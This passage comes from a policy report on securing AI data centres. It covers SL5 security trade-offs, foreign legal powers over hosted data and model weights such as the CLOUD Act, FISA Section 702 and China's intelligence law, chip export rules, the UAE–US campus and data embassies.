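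Even a closed network may have connections to the internet that no one knows about. To test the isolation of some classified networks, government agencies run software inside them that constantly tries to contact the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had unintended connections about 300 times a year. The test could also be useful at an SL5 site, since the site's physical plans cannot show whether its network is isolated in practice.

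### Secrecy against survival

The attacks of 2026 destroyed buildings and cut off services, and as far as is known, nobody used them to steal a model. RAND's scale was not designed for such attacks. Its 2024 study covers only the theft of weights, not integrity or availability. It lists military takeover because soldiers could take the weights, but it does not cover a drone strike that only destroys the building. The SL5 draft includes availability among its goals, but most of its physical rules protect secrets. Shielded walls, for example, would not stop a missile and do not enclose the cooling units.

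Some secrecy rules make a site easier to disable. RAND's SL5 list puts security ahead of availability, for example by forbidding engineers to connect an outside device to repair a critical fault. It also rules out any back-up way to recover encryption keys, so if a fire destroys the only hardware that holds a key, encrypted copies elsewhere become useless. Operators can also use security as a reason to turn inspectors away, as the operator in Daejeon did before the fire there. An SL5 site would need to exempt firefighters from its escort rule, and should practise using the exemption.

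The draft also limits each Weight Enclave to one facility. A company can keep a second copy of its weights in another enclave, but it must send large transfers by courier on encrypted drives. The second copy protects the finished model if a building is lost, but it also gives the company another site to guard. It does not protect a training run spread over both sites. If each training step takes ten seconds, a daily courier allows the machines to exchange results only once every 8,640 steps. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges as a speculative option for some kinds of training, and admit that distributed training may be infeasible. Their rules encourage a company to build one large campus, even though the strikes in the Gulf are a reason to build several.

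A good first step before choosing a security level would be to list the losses a company cannot accept, before considering any attacker. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes using a method of this kind to plan a secure AI data centre. STPA was developed to prevent accidents, and it works backwards from a loss to the failures of control that could cause it. "The site stops working" would be on the list whether the cause was a spy, a drone or a faulty pump. Specialists still have to fill in the details, and the method does not determine how many guards to hire.

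### Who decides that a site is good enough?

A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the SL5 draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the facility. That person may judge the building very well but works for executives who have spent billions on it and want it open. The draft itself raises the question of whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Another RAND report, based partly on the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries, lists verification and enforcement as two of the four things a security regime needs. The draft does not yet include outside verification, so independent certification would be the obvious addition.

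Outside testers may have a financial interest in the testing they recommend. The company Irregular sells security testing to AI labs, and one of its founders co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, which calls for well-funded external testing from SL3 upwards. *AI Security Priorities*, which has authors from Irregular, discloses that its recommendations on testing and auditing could expand the market for the company's services. The recommendations may still be right, but a buyer should ask what each test would find that a cheaper one would not.

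### The cost to research

Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave. They must test and sign every program before it enters. AI research depends on quick experiments, and waiting even a day for approval could turn an afternoon's work into a week's. To reduce these delays, the draft lets researchers and AI models run unapproved experiments in confined machines outside the enclave. These experiments can't have direct access to the weights, which rules out some work on how models function internally.

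Staffing adds to the cost. Keeping two cleared people in one hall around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year, or about ten full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. A campus with 18 such halls would need about 175, not counting escorts for repair crews. This is affordable for a $39 billion campus, but finding qualified people who will accept the monitoring and travel rules may be harder than paying them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues expect similar burdens for protecting research ideas against strong states, including isolated workplaces and limits on remote work, and leave each organisation to decide which ideas justify them.

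RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. A company that adopts the limit will probably be safer from spies but slower than a rival that does not, and may lose its lead.

Building the expensive walls early and delaying the working restrictions until a model needs them could reduce this cost. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to create that option, and the task force's six-month target follows the same idea. It is hard to know when to impose the restrictions, but they have to be in place before the model is finished, because without a limit on outbound data, an ordinary link of 10 gigabits a second can carry 2 terabytes out of the building in 27 minutes.

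## Laws and cases on foreign access to hosted data and models

A government with legal power over a company can order it to copy model weights. The company's own staff carry out the order over links that guards have already approved, so no official has to visit the building or the country. A spy inside an SL5 facility, by contrast, has to get the weights past a limit on outbound data.

### Place, company, staff and keys

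The state where a data centre stands has jurisdiction over the site, so it can send police with a warrant or, at the extreme, seize the building. A state with jurisdiction over the company can order its head office to retrieve data from servers abroad. Employees are subject to the law of the country they live in, even if they work on machines in another country.

Encrypted data that has been handed over can be read only with the keys. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-linked company's data centres in China. It also moved the encryption keys there, so the Chinese authorities no longer had to go through American courts to access the data.

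These powers can belong to different states. An American company with support engineers in India might run a data centre in Frankfurt for a Swiss bank that keeps its encryption keys in Zurich. Moving the servers to Paris would put the site under French instead of German jurisdiction but change nothing else.

### The CLOUD Act

In a drugs investigation, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for data on a server in Ireland. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the law did not reach data stored abroad. Congress settled the matter with the *CLOUD Act* (2018), which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

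The duty falls on companies, including cloud providers, that carry electronic communications or offer the public computer storage or processing. A landlord that rents out only floor space and power is probably exempt. The company must also be subject to US jurisdiction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the Act did not extend that jurisdiction to any new companies.

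An order can cover the contents of a customer's communications and records about the customer. To get contents, investigators must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a specific crime, and the warrant must describe the data precisely, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Act does not mention AI models, but US law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of data, so weights that a customer uploads to a cloud are probably covered. A developer's weights on its own machines are not customer data, though prosecutors could seek them with an ordinary warrant or subpoena.

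A provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change an order because it conflicts with foreign law. The court may agree only if three conditions hold: the customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States, disclosure would break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, and the interests of justice favour cancelling or changing the order. The judge weighs factors such as the penalties the provider would face abroad and whether investigators could get the data another way. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but normally does not have to hand it over.

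A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain and Australia have agreements in force. Talks with the EU began in 2019 but had produced no agreement by the end of 2025. Without an agreement, a provider can still ask an American judge to consider European law under older case law, but it does not get the Act's automatic pause.

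Other countries claim similar powers. The U.S. Department of Justice lists France, Ireland, Spain and the United Kingdom among those that can compel companies to produce data stored abroad. Since August 2026, EU rules have let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored, within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. European ownership does not prevent such orders. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia.

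### Section 702 and its expiry

The CLOUD Act is mainly a tool for criminal investigators. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was written for intelligence agencies, and its targets need not be suspected of a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies then choose foreigners outside the United States as targets, without a court order for each one, and direct companies to help collect the targets' communications. The law required companies to provide whatever information, facilities or assistance the collection needed, and to keep the collection secret.

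For years the law covered telecoms companies, cloud providers and other communications services. In 2022 the surveillance court sided with an unnamed company that had refused to take part. NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill* cites unidentified sources who said the service in dispute was a data centre, which did not itself let users send or receive messages. The appeal court agreed with the company but noted that Congress could update the law, according to a case summary by Haska (2024).

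Congress widened the definition in April 2024. The new version, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, adds any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It excludes hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but includes the employees and custodians of every company it covers. Read literally, it applies to a colocation landlord that has never seen a tenant's data and to the contractor who repairs the racks. The Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch suggests that it could also cover cleaning companies.

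The Senate Intelligence Committee said it meant the clause to cover only the type of service at issue in the court case. Its *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), published in the Congressional Record, added that the government intended to use the clause on an "extremely small" number of companies. The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of those companies and a report every six months. But the statement appeared 12 days after the law passed, so a court might give it little weight. The Senate committee also promised to narrow the clause in a later bill. The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel* reported that the House Intelligence Committee left the change out of its own version. The broad wording was still in force in June 2026.

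The whole of Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, including the equipment clause. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against renewal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. The House had passed an extension to 2029 by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

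Surveillance continued because the surveillance court had already approved a year of it. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter limits on the programme, dates the approval to 17 March 2026. Directives already in force remain binding until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A company can challenge a directive before the court. The government can also ask the court to compel the company to comply, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Defense One (2026) reports that the court typically has up to 30 days to rule on the government's request. In 2008, Yahoo lost a challenge to a similar arrangement after refusing a directive issued under a predecessor law that had since expired.

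It is less clear whether the agencies may add new targets during the lapse, but the lapse seems to have had little practical effect so far. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially.

If Congress does nothing, the remaining authority ends on 17 March 2027. The government would then generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such orders can also require a landlord or custodian to help, so the government could still compel a data centre operator to assist, but only for one approved target at a time. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits.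 Opponents want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is shorter and much vaguer. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret anything they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Other articles allow officers, with approval, to enter restricted premises, examine files and requisition communications equipment or buildings.

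The law therefore applies to a Chinese cloud company, its engineers and the owner of its building. It does not list what they can be told to hand over, so model weights, passwords and keys could all count as necessary assistance. Article 10 allows intelligence work abroad, and Article 7 contains no exception for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

Companies have few ways to contest a demand. The law requires agencies to respect people's lawful rights and lets anyone report an officer who exceeds the agency's powers, but it provides no hearing before an independent judge. Obstruction can lead to up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges. The two American laws also have weaknesses, but both let a provider challenge a demand before a judge.

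Chinese officials deny that the law obliges companies to spy abroad, and some legal scholars read "in accordance with the law" as a real limit. Others argue that the wording hardly matters, because a company in a one-party state could not safely refuse an agency's request even without Article 7. On that view, repealing the law would not make a Chinese provider much safer for a foreign customer. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that amendments to the separate Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also widened that law's reach outside China.

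### Microsoft's answer to the French Senate

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. A senator asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He also said Microsoft examined every request and resisted those without a proper legal basis.

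The answer only restated a law that had been public for seven years, though European critics treated it as a confession. No executive of a company subject to US jurisdiction could honestly have promised more. His assurance that such a transfer had never happened is harder to assess, because directives under Section 702 are secret and a manager in Paris might not know of one.

### Suspension under sanctions

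A state can also order a company to stop serving a customer. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person without permission. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

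Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns a single mailbox and the other the whole organisation, but they don't establish whether Microsoft or the court disconnected the mailbox. The ICC later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

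European sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. Days later, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

Neither the CLOUD Act's 14-day motion nor holding the encryption keys helps when sanctions cause a provider to suspend service, because nobody is asking for data. Sanctioned people can sue the government or ask the US Treasury to take them off the list, but they normally lose the service in the meantime. A customer that fears suspension needs a usable copy of its data and models with a provider outside the reach of the same sanctions.

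### Engineers in China on Pentagon systems

A system can be hosted in its own country by a domestic company and still depend on people abroad. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems of the US Defense Department. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they gave instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands.

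Many escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers they supervised, and an escort who can't read a script can't tell whether it makes a repair or installs a back door. The engineers were subject to China's National Intelligence Law, so Chinese intelligence officers could have ordered them to help. ProPublica did not report that this had happened.

Microsoft said that the arrangement followed government requirements and that its staff abroad had no direct access to customer data. It stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems within days. The Pentagon ordered an outside audit, and in December 2025 Congress barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from such work. The ban restricts where engineers can be based but doesn't ensure that US escorts have the skill to check what engineers in other countries ask for.

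### Europe's rules

France has the strictest established scheme. SecNumCloud, a certificate issued by the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, combines ordinary security requirements with protection against foreign law. A certified provider must have its headquarters in the EU and store and administer customer data there. Shareholders based outside the EU may each hold at most 24 percent of the company, and together at most 39 percent. A 2024 French law requires state bodies to use clouds with this kind of protection for particularly sensitive data.

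The European Commission wrote its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 for a €180 million cloud tender. The framework rates a service from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives and combines the ratings into a weighted score. Supply chain counts for 20 percent of the score, while legal protection and control of data count for 10 percent each. A provider that scored nothing on legal protection but full marks on everything else would still reach 90 percent. To exclude such a provider, a buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and reject any bid that falls short.

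The framework is a purchasing tool and does not bind hospitals or companies. Broader legislation has been slower. An EU-wide cloud certificate stalled for years, partly because governments disagreed about excluding American providers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. The Commission's 2026 work programme also included a Cloud and AI Development Act. Such proposals become law only if the European Parliament and national governments approve them.

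Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though a company may sometimes have another lawful ground for the transfer. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take measures against unlawful foreign access to non-personal data. A provider that complies with an American order can face penalties under these rules, but American courts can still issue such orders.

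### The providers' reply and the limits of local ownership

American providers say they contest improper orders and increasingly design their systems so that their own staff cannot read customers' data. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. In January 2026 AWS opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, run by EU residents through German companies. This reduces the risk from support staff abroad and from a lost connection to the United States. But Amazon still owns the companies, and an American court could ask whether it controls their data in practice.

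Providers also point out that a European-owned cloud can still depend on foreign technology. A typical AI hall in Europe runs American software on accelerators designed by Nvidia in California and made in Taiwan. An export ban could stop deliveries of spare parts or new chips, and a software supplier could withhold security updates.

The argument is correct about supplies but weaker about data. Nvidia holds no copy of the records that a German provider processes on Nvidia chips, so an order to Nvidia would normally produce none of them. European ownership can therefore remove one means of compelled access, but the customer still depends on American industry. For example, S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software and received the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. If Google stopped sending updates, the service could keep running for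 a time, but unrepaired security flaws would accumulate.

Local rules can also make services less resilient. The Emirati insurance platform, for example, needed permission to move its work abroad. A hospital that may use only domestic sites is better protected from foreign orders but has fewer places to move its systems after a fire. Jabbour notes that EU cybersecurity law already treats cloud and data centre providers as part of a critical sector.

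### A hospital on an American cloud in Frankfurt

Suppose a German hospital rents machines in Frankfurt from an American-owned cloud provider to run a model that summarises patient records. The hospital has trained the model further on its own cases, so the weights may contain traces of those records. It encrypts everything it stores and keeps the keys in a device in its own building.

A US prosecutor investigating a fraud might serve a warrant on a cloud provider's head office for the file of one patient at a German hospital. If the provider is under US jurisdiction and controls the data, it cannot refuse because the servers are abroad. Without a CLOUD Act agreement that covers Germany, the provider cannot use the Act's motion to quash or modify the warrant, but it can ask the judge to consider the GDPR. It can usually tell the hospital about the warrant unless a court has forbidden it.

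If the provider loses, what it can hand over depends on the keys.

| Who holds the keys | Stored records and weights | Data while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Readable | Readable |
| Hospital, in the provider's key service | Readable by the provider's systems while the key is enabled | Readable |
| Hospital, in its own device | Encrypted, unless the hospital releases the key | Readable in the machine's memory |
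| Hospital, in its own device, with confidential computing | Encrypted | Hidden from the provider's software, but not from a physical memory tap |

The prosecutor would therefore get a file that nobody outside the hospital can read. The CLOUD Act imposes no general duty on providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. The prosecutor could still ask the German authorities for help, but that can take many months, and a German court would then decide.

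Intelligence collection is a harder case. If a hosted model summarised a foreign minister's medical records, an agency might want future summaries as well as old files, and it would not need evidence of a crime. Without confidential computing, the provider's administrators could copy each record from memory while the model summarises it. Public rulings have not settled whether a Section 702 directive could force a provider to make those copies.

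The key device lets the hospital stop further decryption, but with a delay. Cloud systems often keep a working key in memory to avoid requesting it constantly. If the system renews that key every hour, the provider could read data for up to an hour after the hospital withdrew permission. The model also stops if the device fails, so the hospital needs a backup of the keys. To prepare for a suspension order, it needs a second copy of the model and records somewhere else, and doctors who know how to work without the model while staff switch over.

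### How often access occurs

These laws set out what a state may demand, but not how often it does so, and published figures give only a partial answer. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Section 702 collection covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. US intelligence agencies counted 291,824 targets in 2024, about 9 percent more than the year before. A target can be a person or a group, and may use several services. The count does not show how many targets' data came from servers in Europe, or whether any directive went to the owner of a data centre.

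The Justice Department told Congress that in the first two years of the British–American agreement on data for criminal investigations, Britain sent 20,142 requests to American providers, while the United States sent 63 to British ones. The difference reflects the fact that most of the large providers are in the United States. The 63 requests do not include American orders to American companies for data in Britain, which do not need the agreement and are the cases that worry European customers most.

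AWS says that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. If accurate, this is the most reassuring figure available, because AWS is the largest cloud provider. But outsiders can't audit it, and US rules let companies report the number of national security orders they receive only in broad bands, such as "0 to 249", which could mean none or 200.

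Gag orders also hide some individual cases, and an order to an engineer in China would leave no public record. A hospital can find out which governments could compel its provider and what the provider could hand over, but there is no sound basis for estimating the yearly probability of such disclosure.

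## Agreements and licences for AI data centres abroad

A company that builds a data centre abroad depends on the host state's promises, because the host has physical power over the site. The government that let it export the chips usually wants promises too.

### What a host state can do

The bluntest measure is seizure, as when Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under state management in July 2023. Democracies also intervene in foreign-owned companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker with its head office in Nijmegen, because it feared the company was moving technology to China. This gave the Netherlands control over the head office but not over Nexperia's factory in China. China stopped exports from that factory, car makers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the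 order in November.

Investment treaties commonly require compensation for a seizure, but arbitration can take years and cannot retrieve copied model weights. The host country could keep using the seized accelerators during that time, even if the exporting country cut off spare parts. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, just over half would still work after seven years. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for more than 40 years without American support.

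The host country can force a shutdown without using soldiers, by cutting the grid supply or the fibre, stopping fuel deliveries, or refusing visas to repair engineers. A shutdown also hurts local customers, so it becomes less attractive the more the host uses the site.

Covert inspection would be harder to notice. The host country's intelligence service could recruit a guard or technician to fit a cheap memory tap. Diversion can be just as hard to notice. Someone may ship chips to a third country, or leave them in the rack and rent access to a customer who could not legally buy them.

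### The 2024 programme for approved data centres

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of advanced AI chips. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User programme for countries where these chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, 2024). Once BIS approved a data centre, suppliers could ship chips to it without a licence for each order. BIS expected about ten applications.

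| Subject | What BIS asked for or could require |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and ties to governments, armed forces or blacklisted organisations |
| Staff | A personnel security plan and rules on who may enter or log in; BIS could bar people working for countries of concern |
| Access logs | A plan for logging and monitoring |
| Inspection | Consent to on-site reviews by US officials |
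| Chip counts | An inventory every six months, with dates of arrival and who received the chips |
| Customers | A list of current and potential customers, then six-monthly reports on what current ones used |
| Equipment | A plan to keep out Chinese-made equipment and Chinese suppliers |
| Host government | Assurances to the United States about safe and secure use |

Most of these items were disclosures. An applicant had to describe its physical security, but the rule set no minimum number of guards or response time. BIS could write binding conditions into each approval letter, so two sites might have faced quite different requirements. An approved company could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

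An inspector can test an inventory by checking a random sample of chips. If a site reports 100,000 chips but 500 are missing, checking 100 of the listed chips at random gives a 39 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.995^100), and checking 600 gives a 95 percent chance. Even a perfect count doesn't show who is using the chips over the internet, so the customer reports mattered as much as the inventory.

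### From national limits to customer checks

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would have faced few limits, and countries in the third tier would have been barred from buying AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the middle tier's limits as numbers of Nvidia H100 chips. In each country, companies without special approval could together buy up to 50,000, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements could buy up to 320,000.

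At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling, 320,000 chips would need roughly 450 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the UAE campus's planned first phase. Under a separate route, companies from top-tier countries could place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in each middle-tier country if they met high security standards, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company with a million accelerators could therefore have put 70,000 in the UAE.

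The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In early 2026 officials drafted a replacement that would have required American permission to ship AI chips almost anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes a lighter review for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with possible inspections for larger orders. A cluster of 200,000 would have required the host government to negotiate with Washington and invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

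Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that President Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with individual countries. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that a country's ability to train its own frontier models might come to depend on White House approval.

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights, and abolished the 2024 programme. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

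The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Together they would draw about a megawatt, a thousandth of the power of the UAE campus's first phase. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

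Suppliers must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator needs permission if it later starts selling restricted access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already sell such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

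Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers diversion more likely there. American-owned companies are exempt if they report their imports. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Malaysia is preparing its own checks and will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

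The new conditions cover who uses the chips much more than who has physical access to them. BIS can still attach site conditions to individual licences, but companies rarely publish these. The 2024 questions about guards, logs and staff were public, and outsiders now have no equivalent list to compare a site against.

### The UAE-US campus

The UAE and the United States announced the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips. The White House said that the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

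G42 leads the project and is building the first phase, Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. The partners' launch announcement did not say who would guard it. An obvious candidate would be the Emirati state force that protects the country's oil facilities and nuclear plant. Guards hired by an American company would still be subject to Emirati law and could not lawfully keep out Emirati police with a valid warrant.

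In July 2026 BIS allowed the UAE government, including its armed forces, to import chips without a licence. It gave the same permission to G42, its cloud business Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. The American companies can also import security equipment for their sites, such as thermal cameras. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists "reserved" in place of addresses for G42 and Core42, and sets no conditions on guards, access logs or chip counts. Unlike the 2024 programme, which approved particular data centres, this rule approves companies wherever they operate in the UAE.

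G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. According to the rule's introduction, they must reapply if they have not become American companies by then. The binding text, however, has no exception for companies that become American. It ends the approval automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming American might not be enough by itself to keep the approval.

Nobody outside the talks seems to know what "becoming American" would involve. Export lawyers quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a clause. Becoming American could mean registering in a US state, selling a majority stake, or putting sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Emirati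 officials had indicated G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it would comply with all applicable requirements.

The two governments have not published the full text of their AI agreement. The unknowns include how many chips the UAE may import, whether American inspectors can enter without notice, and what happens to installed chips if G42 loses its approval. The expiry would stop new licence-free deliveries, but the rule does not order G42 to return chips it already has. A Washington export lawyer quoted by EnterpriseAM says outsiders don't know how the AI deal connects to the two countries' other agreements, which cover investment and military bases.

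### Influence or exposure?

Supporters see the campus as a way to gain capacity and keep the UAE away from Chinese technology. The country has money, land and energy. It will want newer chips every year or two, so the United States keeps some influence after the first delivery. Supporters also cite the war, in which the UAE carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. An American official told the Hindustan Times' source that this had shown the UAE to be a reliable ally.

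Critics fear that the chips will help China. Kayhan's *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE’s Role in Terrorist War on Iran* relays a POLITICO report that Commerce Department staff had warned of this before the July rule, citing G42's past reliance on equipment from China's Huawei. Kayhan is a hardline Iranian newspaper with a motive to discredit the deal, but the underlying report is American. The past link to Huawei shows that G42 once had a route for leaks, but it isn't evidence that chips have leaked since.

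Some critics also see a conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict. The investment doesn't show whether the site is secure, but it makes unpublished safeguards harder to trust.

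The Council on Foreign Relations also objects that no cloud provider in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers there will be no more attacks. This danger would remain even if the host country were perfectly loyal. The UAE's closeness to Washington may increase it, since Iran threatened the campus because of its American connections.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that is located in one state but has the legal protection of another. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars a host state's officials from entering a diplomatic mission without consent. A server hall is not normally a mission, so the two states need a separate agreement.

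Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps copies of essential state records there, such as its land and population registers, so that the Estonian state can keep functioning if a cyberattack or an invasion disables its servers at home. Luxembourg agreed to treat the premises where they are stored as inviolable, which means its officials may not search or requisition them.

Saudi Arabia's proposal is much broader and more commercial. In April 2025, its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three types of hub. A private hub would serve one foreign government. An extended hub would let an operator serve other customers under a foreign state's law. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider would host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that state's court orders. Private and extended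 hubs would need an agreement between the two governments, so their protection would depend heavily on when Saudi Arabia could end it.

Immunity keeps the host country's officials out of the data room, but it does not protect the power station and fibre that the room depends on. If Luxembourg's grid failed or its government cut the supply, Estonia would lose a backup while the original systems kept running in Tallinn. If the same happened at a Saudi hub, a foreign bank that ran its only AI service there would lose the service as soon as the site's generator fuel ran out. The same immunity is worth more to Estonia because it relies on the site only for backup.

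An agreement with the host country may not protect a data centre from seizure by force, since even embassies have been occupied and raided. Iran's government endorsed the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but they came home only in January 1981, after negotiations. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president. Such raids are rare, partly because nearly every government has its own embassies to protect. A country that hosts many foreign data centres but has none abroad has less reason to avoid raiding them.

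Immunity is most useful in ordinary disputes, such as a police search or a landlord's bankruptcy. Encryption with keys held in the home country protects stored copies from soldiers better than immunity does, though this isn't true for a running model. An agreement with the host country also doesn't bind a third country that launches drones.

G42 sells a similar idea under the name "sovereign AI", in which foreign governments use its computers but keep legal and political control over their work. American ownership would undermine this offer because the CLOUD Act would then clearly apply to G42. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the offer. G42 may have to choose between reliable access to chips and selling sovereign AI, which is one of its main reasons for wanting the chips.

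### Foreign owners and equipment at home

Governments also worry about foreign ownership of data centres in their own countries. In the United States, an interagency committee reviews foreign investments for security risks, and the president can block them. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government of certain deals in data infrastructure before completing them.

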